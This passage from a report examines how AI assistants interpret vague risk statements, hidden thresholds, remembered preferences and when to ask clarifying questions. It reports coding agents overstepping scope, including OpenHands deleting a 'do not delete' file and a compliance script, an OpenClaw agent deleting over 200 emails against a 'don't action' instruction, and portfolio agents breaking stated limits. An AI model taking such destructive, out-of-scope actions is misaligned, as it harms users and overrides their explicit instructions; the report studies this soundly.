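The effect is probably smaller across a wider range of tasks. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the effect in them as an upper bound. In the main set of 500, which also varied the style of the request, the files and the temptations, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no indication of scope and 11.8% of those with a statement of what was out of scope. A difference that small could easily be chance. Results from the smaller set also varied between runs. MiniMax-M2.7, tested twice without the statement, overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios in one run and 6.6% in the other.

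An agent may not respect limits even when they are stated. In one run, OpenHands, an open-source coding assistant, received a clean-up request that explicitly stated what was out of scope. It still deleted a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that had to be kept for legal compliance.

The researchers see a scope statement as a problem for a benchmark, because an agent that reads one no longer has to work out the limits for itself. For a user, that is the reason to write one. A sentence such as "delete only temporary files, and ask about anything else" takes little effort, and there is some evidence that it helps.

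The choice of assistant affected overstepping more than the scope statement did. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The paper attributes this to OpenHands's practice of asking before it continues. However, the researchers had turned off confirmation requests in both assistants, so the explanation is uncertain. Caution didn't seem to reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks and Claude Code about 70%.

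These rates don't describe Claude Code in auto mode, since the runs had no permission checks. They may also be somewhat too high, because people who reviewed a sample of 50 runs agreed with only 19 of the 25 overstepping labels that the fixed rules had assigned.

### A clear instruction that failed

In February 2026, an AI agent acted against an instruction much more definite than "some risk is fine". Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been trying out the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 messages.

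Fortune (2026) quotes Yue's account of watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox" after she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of herself ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that controlled it.

The agent may have lost Yue's instruction rather than misread it. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure came during "compaction", in which an agent condenses the record of a long session to make room for more. If the condensed record left out Yue's instruction, the agent no longer had it when it started deleting, and she couldn't have prevented the accident by wording the instruction better.

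The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. That trial gave Yue some reason to trust it, but apparently didn't include the conditions under which the agent failed. Someone who accepts a risky upgrade because ten small ones went smoothly may be making the same mistake.

Yue's posts are the main evidence for what happened, and the story spread partly because of her job. The accident shows that an assistant may need to store a user's limits outside the conversation, where a separate program can enforce them even if the model no longer has the original message. One accident isn't enough to estimate how often agents lose an instruction.

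### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, including when a user's intentions are unclear. The current version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand a user's preferences. Under the revision, models should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves.

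Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right about the similarity, the previous version is still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, though individual rules may have changed.

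#### Unstated intentions and side effects

A previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to make a safe guess when a user's intent is unclear, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. When it takes actions rather than just answering, it should lean towards caution and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If it is still unsure which trade-off the user wants, it should make assumptions that are acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks the user hasn't approved.

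Under this last rule, the assistant should ask what "some risk is fine" means, because the user could plausibly mean a cap on probability or a cap on expected loss, and the two can lead to different decisions about the same upgrade. But the same document also says to assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person and to avoid trivial questions. An assistant could use that to justify going ahead without asking, and the document gives no probability at which one rule should yield to the other.

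For longer tasks, OpenAI wanted the user and the assistant to agree on a scope that covers what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London without mentioning a budget. The assistant proposes a limit of $4,000, lists its other assumptions and waits for the user to confirm. The limit is the assistant's guess, but the user can correct it before the assistant spends any money.

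OpenAI also wanted assistants to record the scope in structured fields, such as a maximum cost and a latest time, so that the platform could enforce it. Such a record might have protected Yue's inbox if it had included her ban on acting without permission and the software had enforced it.

Another of OpenAI's examples closely resembles her case. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. It questions an explicit instruction because deletion would be hard to undo. Some users would find that tiresome, and OpenAI warned that too many requests to confirm trivial actions could train people to approve everything. The question is easier to justify here because archiving is safer and achieves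 nearly the same result.

#### The right to take a risk

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. An independent *Glossary* of its terms defines autonomy as people's right to make informed decisions about matters "within their life and purview". It also lists "background desiderata", the standards a response should meet even if the user would never think to mention them. A user who asks for a library upgrade probably expects to keep their data, so an assistant should need clearer evidence than "some risk is fine" before setting that expectation aside.

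The definition of autonomy supports letting a user go ahead with an upgrade they know may take 20 hours to repair. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the assistant may politely object to a request that seems to be against the user's interests but should respect the user's final decision. By either standard, an assistant would overstep if it refused the upgrade merely because it was more cautious than the user.

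This right covers only informed decisions about the user's own affairs, which don't include, for example, their colleagues' time. A user who clicks "approve" without reading hasn't made an informed decision. Auto mode's default rules reflect the limit to the user's own affairs by blocking changes to shared resources and to jobs the assistant didn't create.

For a few actions, Anthropic doesn't let auto mode act on the user's permission. The checker is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. They can still take the risk, but auto mode can't treat a loose remark from earlier in the session as permission.

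Both companies say their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The documents are evidence of what the developers want, but a user can't rely on them to predict what an assistant will do when told "some risk is fine".

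## What goes wrong when a number is fixed silently

An assistant can't act on "some risk is fine" without applying some threshold. If it goes ahead with upgrades that have a 5% chance of failing and stops at those with a 15% chance, it behaves as if its threshold were between the two, even if nobody wrote one down. Asking the user in doubtful cases doesn't avoid this, because the assistant still has to decide which cases are doubtful. A designer could fairly argue that picking a number silently is fine, since every assistant uses one anyway.

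Some threshold is unavoidable, although it may differ each time if the assistant's choices vary with the wording of a question. But the assistant can tell the user what it is. If the assistant wrote "I'm taking that to mean a chance of up to 9%", the user could reply that 9% is far too high, or that it is fine for this upgrade but not for the next one. A user who isn't told the number can't correct it or limit where it applies. How much this matters depends partly on whether users would notice a wrong number from its results.

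### Why a wrong number can go unnoticed

Suppose one assistant takes "some risk is fine" to allow up to a 1% chance of a 20-hour repair, and another takes it to allow up to 9%. Both go ahead with an upgrade that has a 0.5% chance of failing, and both stop at one with a 20% chance. They act differently only when the chance is between 1% and 9%.

Now suppose the user would stop at 1% but has the assistant that stops at 9%. Out of 100 upgrades, 80 have less than a 1% chance of failing, 15 have a 4% chance, and 5 have more than a 9% chance. The assistant makes 15 upgrades that the user would have refused, but there is a 54% chance that none of them fails. Even if one does fail, the user had agreed to some risk and can't tell from a single failure whether its probability was 0.5% or 4%.

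The opposite mistake is even harder to spot, because nothing breaks and the user has no reason to investigate. If the user would accept a 9% risk and the assistant silently skips every upgrade above 1%, the user misses an average gain of 1.1 hours on each of the 15 upgrades, or about 17 hours in all.

A developer can miss the problem too, because tests that use only clearly safe and clearly dangerous upgrades would give the same results for both assistants. To tell them apart, the developer would need to test upgrades whose risk falls between the two assistants' thresholds.

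### A system that writes its numbers down

Some systems turn vague words into explicit limits. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, describe a test environment in which an AI agent invests an imaginary $1 million in large American companies, using market data from March and April 2026. The investor's attitude to risk enters as a word or a short description, which OpenPM converts into numbers before the agent starts:

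- "Conservative" means at most 5% of the money in any one company, at most 30 companies, and 10% in cash.
- "Balanced" means at most 10% in any one company and at most 20 companies.
- "Aggressive" means at most 25% in any one company and at most 10 companies.

If the investor writes something else, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model fills in the same fields and rates its own confidence. When that confidence is low or the description contradicts itself, OpenPM flags the problem and uses the "balanced" limits.

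Turning the word "conservative" into numerical limits has advantages over passing the word to a model and leaving the rest to its judgement. An ordinary program trims any proposed portfolio that breaks a limit, so the limits hold even if the model fails to apply them. Each run also saves its settings and a report on whether the portfolio complied. Someone who thinks 5% is the wrong limit can find it in the records and argue against it.

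In the 90 portfolios that Cai and colleagues built under the "balanced" limits for their main experiment, the models never proposed more than 10% in one company. The largest holding was exactly 10% in 24 of them, which suggests the limit influenced what the models chose as well as what they avoided.

#### What the investor never said

An investor who says "conservative" hasn't mentioned 5%, 30 companies or 10% in cash, and may not have been thinking about the kind of loss these limits address. If one company collapses, a "conservative" investor loses at most 5% of their money and an "aggressive" one up to 25%. But if all share prices fall by 30%, a "conservative" portfolio with 90% in shares loses 27%, while a fully invested "balanced" or "aggressive" one loses 30%. A cautious retiree is probably at least as worried about a general fall as about one company's collapse, and the "conservative"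 limits hardly protect them from it.

Other designers have given the same words quite different meanings. *PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) tested models that could also buy bonds, property, commodities and cryptocurrency. The table compares its limits with OpenPM's.

| Label | OpenPM: most in one company | OpenPM: most companies | PortBench: most in shares and cryptocurrency | PortBench: largest fall in value allowed |
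|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 40% | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | 65% | 20% |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | 90% | 35% |

A "conservative" portfolio in OpenPM can hold 90% of its money in shares, the most that PortBench allows an "aggressive" one, partly because OpenPM's agents can't buy bonds. Still, neither set of numbers came from an investor, and someone who saw only the label couldn't tell which set applied to them.

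The choice of label can also change the result a lot. In one OpenPM run, the agent put 8.5% of the money into Intel, whose shares then more than doubled. That holding earned $104,000 of the portfolio's $110,000 gain. The "conservative" limit would have cut the holding to 5% and its gain to about $61,000. If Intel's price had collapsed instead, the same limit would have reduced the investor's loss. Either way, a large sum would have depended on a percentage the investor hadn't chosen.

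Resetting unclear descriptions to "balanced" doubles the limit for a cautious investor who expressed themselves badly, even though the setting sounds neutral. OpenPM flags these cases, which is better than guessing silently, but a flag in a log helps the investor only if someone shows it to them before the agent starts trading. Cai and colleagues report results only from runs with the "balanced" setting, so the results don't show how well the language model interprets free text or how often the reset would be wrong. OpenPM is a research tool with no real investors who could say whether the numbers matched what they meant.

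### When the number exists only in the model's behaviour

PortBench sets explicit limits but doesn't enforce them. It showed the ten models it tested the limits when they interpreted the market and decided what to buy or sell, but not when they next decided how much to put into each investment. In 2024, nine of the ten "conservative" portfolios broke the limits on what they could hold at all 11 monthly decisions, and the tenth complied only twice. In simulations of three past market declines, every model's "conservative" portfolio fell by more than 10% at least once.

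Switching the label from "conservative" to "aggressive" did raise the proportion of money in shares and cryptocurrency, by 17.5 percentage points on average. The models adjusted in the right direction but did not reach the numbers that defined the label. An investor who saw "conservative" on such a portfolio would have had even less reason to trust the word than one using OpenPM.

Ordinary financial advice from a chatbot may have no written limit. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how such advice depends on a client's answer to one question about risk. They used a survey that asked the same American households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. In 2009, 41% of people gave a different answer. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models and asked what percentage of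 each household's savings should be in shares. They then asked again, changing only the answer about risk.

Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended percentage moved by 24 to 35 points on average, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Each model therefore had a fairly stable way of turning an answer into a number, but the client never saw it. Bakshi and colleagues point out that clients can't know that choosing a neighbouring box would have moved their savings by 20 points.

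Some of the hidden rules were extreme. In another test, clients rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, advised every client who answered 0 to hold no shares, whatever their age or wealth. A client could easily choose 0 to mean "be very careful" without expecting that advice.

The study can't show what percentage was right for anyone. The 2008 financial crisis also fell between the two surveys, so some people probably changed their minds for good reasons. But the comparison shows how much money can depend on a translation that the client can't inspect.

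The hidden number also depends on the model, as it did in the experiments with gambles. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports the results of giving an investor questionnaire to three model families: Llama came out fairly conservative, Gemini moderate and GPT moderately aggressive. A company that switched models could therefore change its clients' investments even if its instructions stayed the same.

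#### A hidden correction

Designers can make this worse while trying to fix it. Bakshi and colleagues added a line telling the models that answers to the risk question are not very reliable, which is true. For most models, this made the advice steadier. But for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended holding in shares rose from 4% to 22%. The models had moved these clients towards a typical portfolio, much as OpenPM resets unclear descriptions to "balanced", though no written rule required it.

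Overriding an answer without telling the client could usefully correct a mistake, but it also meant disregarding a clear statement from any client who meant what they said. The model can't tell from one answer which kind of client it has. In a scripted test, asking the client one question removed nearly all of the unwanted change, because the client could say whether the new answer was a mistake.

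### How a hidden number causes further errors

Even a reasonable number can cause trouble if the assistant uses it for something the user didn't have in mind. Researchers have tested how assistants misuse remembered preferences, but not preferences about risk. For most of the other errors below, there are good arguments but no direct measurements of how often they happen.

#### A limit mistaken for a forecast

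Suppose a user says of an upgrade, "I'm OK with it if it's unlikely to break," and the assistant records "risk of failure: 5%". The 5% is a guess at the risk the user would accept, but another part of the system may later treat it as an estimate of how likely the upgrade is to fail. If a repair would take 20 hours, that part would set aside 5% of that time, or one hour. If the chance of failure is 30%, the average repair time is six hours, and the assistant should have stopped to ask the user.

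A milder version of this problem can happen even when the assistant never writes down a number. The assistant might take the user's relaxed tone as a sign that the program is robust and run fewer tests, when the user may know nothing about the program.

#### Larger stakes and longer tasks

If the assistant saves the 9% threshold from a small upgrade and reuses it where a failure would lose 2,000 hours, it will accept far too much risk even though it follows its record correctly, because the record omits the size of the loss the user had in mind.

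Investment limits have the same weakness. A 10% limit on holdings in any one company lets someone with $10,000 to spare invest $1,000 in it, but lets a retiree whose entire savings are $1 million invest $100,000. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that investment advice from language models depends almost entirely on how much risk clients say they are willing to take, and neglects how much they can afford to lose. This is indirect evidence that models wouldn't adjust a remembered risk tolerance when the stakes changed.

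A number chosen for one action can end up being applied to fifty, and the small risks then add up to more than the user meant to accept when picturing a single upgrade. For this reason, *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tracks an agent's activity over a whole task, but its default limits come from past runs of similar tasks rather than from the user.

Limits on single investments can similarly miss the total risk. OpenPM's "conservative" limits would allow a portfolio of 30 companies from the same industry at 3% each. The portfolios in PortBench had 73 holdings on average, but the models put much of the money into investments that tend to rise and fall together. Zhao and colleagues calculated that spreading the money evenly within each type of investment would have reduced the portfolios' estimated volatility by 8.5% on average.

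#### A remembered preference in the wrong place

Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations. If a user says in January that they don't mind gambling with a little spare money, the assistant might save "User is comfortable with risk". In March, it might consult that note before upgrading a library that the user's whole team depends on.

Such notes are common, and users seldom ask for them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users who donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% without an explicit request. Another model classified 77% of the memories as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. For example, when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". The same kind of step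 could turn "Some risk is fine" into "User is risk-tolerant".

The 9% may be somewhat too high, because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Users can read and delete their memories, so these notes aren't completely hidden, but people can't be expected to check for a note they don't know exists.

Even an accurate note can do harm if the assistant applies it everywhere. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models notes about a user's preferred style, such as a liking for jokes or emojis, and asked them to write formal messages to people like tax officials and loan officers. The models used preferences that didn't belong in the message 38% to 86% of the time. One loan application opened with a greeting to a "Financial Wizard". All ten models could recall the preferences perfectly, so they erred in deciding when to use them. Telling four of the models to be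 selective helped a lot, but the lowest error rate was still 13%.

Newer models have a similar problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the same request in two situations, where a remembered preference suited one but not the other. In one case, the user liked only hand-poured coffee but had just enough credit left for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. Across the test, models followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of scored pairs and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%.

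These experiments involve coffee, jokes and other everyday tastes, and an automatic judge scored most of the answers. Models might be more careful with notes about risk, but nobody seems to have tested that. If they do apply such notes everywhere, the errors could be serious, because an assistant can infer little from a note about investments about how much risk the user accepts with software.

#### A guess that becomes the user's own figure

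If an assistant guesses a limit and writes "maximum chance of failure: 5%" in its plan, a reader can't tell from those words that the number was a guess. A second agent that takes over the task may refuse an upgrade with a 6% chance of failing because "the user's limit is 5%", or accept one at 4.9% with the same confidence. An agent that read the original "some risk is fine" might have asked what it meant, but an exact figure like 5% looks like a settled decision.

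In OpenPM, an investor could get the 10% limit by choosing "balanced", by writing something that the language model interpreted as "balanced", or by writing something it couldn't interpret. The program that enforces the limit treats all three cases alike.

To prevent this, the assistant should store the source along with the number. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that agents keep what they observed separate from what they inferred, and record the evidence for each memory. Otherwise, anyone who checks the memory later can see its content but not what it was based on. *VISAGENT* (2026), a voice assistant, already keeps separate records of preferences that users stated, habits it inferred from repeated choices, and details of the current task. For the upgrade, a useful note might read, "5%, my guess from 'some risk is fine', for this library only."

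*HabitusMem* (2026) found that marking the status of a remembered constraint makes it available to an agent but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey the constraint. This is another reason to have a separate program enforce important limits.

#### Who answers for the loss

Suppose the assistant goes ahead with an upgrade that has an 8% chance of failure, the upgrade fails, and the log reads "within the user's stated risk tolerance". The user said only that some risk was fine, and the assistant or its designer decided that this included 8%. The log makes the user look responsible for a choice they never made, and they may believe they made it because they remember agreeing to something.

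The same could happen with OpenPM's compliance reports. A "conservative" portfolio could lose 27% in a market crash while the report correctly showed that it had stayed within every limit. The report would prove that the agent had followed the designers' definition of "conservative", but not that the investor had accepted such a loss.

The user still bears some responsibility. Anyone who says "some risk is fine" about an upgrade has accepted at least a small chance of needing an ordinary repair, and can't fairly blame the assistant if a 0.5% chance of one comes true. The case for blaming the assistant or its designer gets stronger as the risk rises above what every plausible reading of the statement would allow. At 8%, some users would have agreed to the upgrade and others would have refused, and the assistant went ahead without finding out whether this user would agree.

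## When a clarifying question is worth asking

An assistant that isn't sure what its user means by "some risk is fine" can ask before it acts. But every question takes the user's time, and many answers wouldn't change what the assistant does. The assistant therefore needs a way to estimate in advance whether an answer is worth the user's time.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes such a method for LookOut, a scheduling assistant in Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. Based on that estimate, it opened the calendar and drafted an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

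The best choice depends on what each outcome is worth to the user. Suppose that opening the calendar saves 30 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 30 if they don't, and that a question takes 10 seconds to answer. If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, acting saves 30p − 30(1 − p) seconds on average, asking saves 20p − 10(1 − p), and doing nothing saves zero. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below one third, ask when p is between one third and two thirds, and open the calendar when p is above two thirds.

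The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be more certain before it opens one. If answering took 15 seconds instead of 10, both thresholds would equal one half and asking would never be the best choice. Users could set both thresholds themselves, or tell LookOut how good or bad each outcome was and let it calculate them.

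In LookOut, the uncertainty was whether the user wanted the action at all. But a user who asks for a library upgrade and adds "some risk is fine" does want the upgrade, provided it works. The uncertainty here is how much a failure would hurt them or how much risk they would accept, so the assistant has to compare what it should do under each reading.

### What an answer is worth for the upgrade

Suppose the upgrade still saves 2 hours if it succeeds and has a 4% chance of failing, but the assistant isn't sure how long a failure would take to repair. It sees a 90% chance that the repair would take 20 hours and a 10% chance that it would take 200, because the program may depend on a database that has no backup. The user cares only about the average result.

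If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the average gain is 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200), or 0.40 hours. If it asks and learns that a repair would take 20 hours, it goes ahead and gains 1.12 hours on average. If it learns that a repair would take 200 hours, going ahead would lose 6.08 hours on average, so it leaves the library alone and gains nothing. The average gain from asking is therefore 0.9 × 1.12 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.01 hours. That is 0.61 hours, about 36 minutes, more than going ahead without asking, so the assistant should ask if the question would take less of the user's time than that.

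The table repeats the calculation for other chances of failure. Where going ahead would lose time on average, the assistant's best option without an answer is to leave the library alone, which counts as zero.

| Chance of failure | Average result of going ahead at once | Average result of asking first | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.80 hours | 1.80 hours | None |
| 2% | 1.20 hours | 1.40 hours | 12 minutes |
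| 4% | 0.40 hours | 1.01 hours | 36 minutes |
| 5% | 0 hours | 0.81 hours | 49 minutes |
| 8% | −1.20 hours | 0.22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10% | −2.00 hours | 0 hours | None |

At a 0.5% risk, the upgrade is worthwhile whether the repair would take 20 hours or 200, and at 10% it isn't worthwhile for either repair time. The repair time changes the decision only between about 1% and 9%. The assistant should ask when plausible readings of the user's words call for different actions. Vagueness alone isn't a reason to ask, since "some risk is fine" is equally vague at every risk level. A precise statement can also need a question. For example, a user who says "stop above 5%" may have had only an ordinary repair in mind, while the assistant may be about to risk their data.

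The method also works when the assistant knows the stakes but not the user's attitude to risk. Suppose a failure would certainly take 20 hours to repair, the chance of failure is 6%, and the user is equally likely to be risk-neutral or to have the cautious, squared risk function from Buchak's theory. The upgrade is worth 0.68 hours to a risk-neutral user and −0.56 hours to a cautious one. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.06 hours on average and asking first is worth 0.34, so the answer is worth about 17 minutes. That is less than half the value of the question about the database, even though the assistant is far less sure about the user here than it was about the repair.

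These figures are accurate only if the assistant's probabilities are. With a 4% chance of failure, an overconfident assistant that thought a failure had only a 1% chance of taking 200 hours to repair would value the same answer at less than 4 minutes, and might not ask. The calculation also assumes that the user answers correctly. If users with an irreplaceable database objected only 14% of the time, roughly how often Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command, the question would be worth about 5 minutes instead of 36.

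### Experiments on asking about missing details

#### Weighing an answer against its cost

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models do this calculation themselves. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers, updates its probabilities for each one, and estimates how much asking would improve its final choice. It then subtracts a fixed penalty per question. If the best question still has a value above zero, the model asks it; otherwise, it acts.

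The researchers tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping from an incomplete request. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence was high enough. The method matched or beat the best of these rules in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler rules separately for each condition. The next table shows scores for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the animal and disease tasks combined.

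| Cost set for each question | Best simpler rule | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method's largest gain, 1.36 points, came at the middle of the five costs, although the paper's summary places it "in high-cost settings". At the two highest costs the method did worse than a simpler rule, and at the highest it also did worse than never asking. It may have overestimated how informative the answers would be, since it relied on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals. An assistant using this method might therefore still ask a very busy user too many questions.

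A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward for correctly identifying an animal, and in one worked example the method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence rule would have stopped. An assistant needs to do the same when a failure would lose 200 hours instead of 20. But the researchers specified the value of each outcome in advance, and an assistant handling an upgrade may have to ask the user for it.

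#### Long tasks with details removed

The 285 tasks in *LHAW*, by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), are closer to what assistants do at work. The researchers took office, programming and tool-use tasks, removed one or two details from each, and let the agent question a language model that played the user and knew the missing details.

On the tool-use tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 42% to 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 39% to 71%, where success meant finishing the task in at least one of three attempts. Both gained 32 points, but Sonnet asked about half as many questions. On the programming tasks, however, Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%.

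The researchers also changed how much a question seemed to burden the user by telling Sonnet either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. Over 300 runs, Sonnet asked the executive 124 questions, and asking raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 points. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points, and with the waiting user it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points and the next 80 only 2.3, which suggests that Sonnet dropped the less useful questions first when it thought the user was busy.

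When the researchers replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", instead of deleting it, agents often made a confident but wrong assumption. The vague phrase appears to fill a gap that an agent might otherwise notice. Similarly, an assistant may be more likely to ask for clarification when a user says nothing about risk than when the user says "some risk is fine".

#### When the answer arrives

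Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied the timing of clarification on 84 tasks from the same collection. They supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work, rather than waiting for agents to ask. On tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work had a success rate of 0.78, compared with 0.40 for agents that never learned it. The rate was 0.50 when agents learned the goal after 30% of the work, and by 70% the information no longer helped.

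A limit on risk is more like what the researchers call a constraint, a rule about how to do the task. On programming tasks, agents had a success rate of 0.81 when they learned a missing constraint early, 0.68 when they learned it after 90% of the work, and 0.56 when they never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any detail supplied after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Late answers about constraints still helped, probably because the agent could go back and change its code, but they wouldn't help an assistant that had already overwritten a database.

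On their own, agents asked clarifying questions late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

#### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes one such method, CIGAsk. One reward teaches the model when to ask by adding points when it asks about an ambiguous request and subtracting them when it asks about a clear one or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. Another teaches it what to ask by measuring how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer.

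On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked a clarifying question for 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. When trained without the first reward, it asked for only 17% of the ambiguous ones. Without the second, it still asked often but gave worse answers afterwards. One request was for a company's "operating loss carryforward" (losses it can set against later tax), and the table listed two years. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeated the request. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

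The trained model asked about 26% of clear requests. Because only 16% of the requests in this collection were ambiguous, about three in five of its questions would have been unnecessary. Most of a coding assistant's actions are also probably safe enough that no answer would change what it does, so even if it asked about only a modest share of them, its needless questions could outnumber its useful ones.

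*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate small model trained to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. It raised their success rate by an average of 3.7 percentage points while adding only 0.3 steps to a task. In a more detailed comparison, the untrained version asked 4.2 questions per task without improving success, while the trained one improved it with 1.3. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another model judged to be good, success fell below the level with no questions, so questions that look sensible evidently don't always help.

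The best evidence about real users comes from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, by Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026). Seventy-six people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator, while an assistant asked them questions until they chose to stop. They played 456 rounds, half with an ordinary small model and half with one the researchers had trained on simulated users. The trained model led to images closer to the originals, and people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary model. Although the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, the average round took 440 seconds instead of 534.

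#### Missing facts and missing tolerances

All these experiments concern missing facts or ordinary preferences, such as a year, a file, a flight or the contents of a picture, rather than how much risk the user would accept. The simulated users could look up the missing detail, and the people in the image study had the picture in front of them. But a user who says "some risk is fine" may never have settled on a limit, and may have to make one up when the assistant asks.

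CIGAsk's training method would also need changing, because it relies on someone labelling each request as ambiguous or clear. If a user says "Upgrade the library, some risk is fine", the assistant should ask a question when the chance of failure is 4% but not when it is 0.5%, so no single label would be right. The experiments support asking specific questions early and stopping when further answers would add little, but they don't show that an assistant can learn a user's risk tolerance by asking.

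### What to ask about a risk

An assistant deciding whether to go ahead could ask, "What probability of failure would you accept?" or "If this fails, you lose a day's work. Should I go ahead?" None of the experiments compared these wordings, but the evidence on how people express risk suggests problems with both.

The first question asks for the decision threshold itself, so the answer could be reused for later upgrades with the same stakes. But many people don't have a number ready. When researchers ask for one directly, the answers often cluster on multiples of ten and differ from the threshold that the same person's values imply. The question also doesn't name the harm, so a user who answers "10%" may be thinking only of a 20-hour repair.

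The second question describes a loss that the user can picture but omits its probability. If an upgrade saves 2 hours when it works and loses an 8-hour day's work when it fails, it gains 1.6 hours on average at a 4% chance of failure and loses 2 hours on average at a 40% chance. The question would be the same in both cases, so the user would have to guess which one applied. It is also easy to approve out of habit because it is phrased as a request to go ahead.

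A better question gives both the odds and the stakes: "This upgrade would save you about 2 hours, but there's about a 1 in 25 chance that it fails and you lose a day's work. Should I go ahead?" The user then has to judge only one gamble instead of inventing a general rule. A "yes" settles this upgrade but shows only that the user accepts at least a 4% chance of this loss.

Sometimes the assistant should ask about a fact instead of the user's risk tolerance. In the calculation above, it was unsure about the database, so it should ask, "Is there a backup of this database? Without one, a failed upgrade could take 200 hours to repair instead of 20." The user can answer that from what they already know. Asking "How much risk are you comfortable with?" resembles the untrained model's request for more context and may only get "some is fine" again.

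The assistant should also avoid asking for a fact and for permission in the same question. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes requests for information, like "Which of the two files do you mean?", from requests for permission, like "May I permanently delete this file?" When models stopped to ask, the researchers replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action," which settled simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time but was much less reliable when the model had also asked for information. A user who replies "yes" to "Is there a backup, and shall I go ahead?" may have answered only the second half. Pu and colleagues likewise found that packing several questions into one was the most common fault in agents' questions. The assistant could instead offer distinct choices, such as upgrading now, making a backup first, or leaving the library alone.

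### What a question costs

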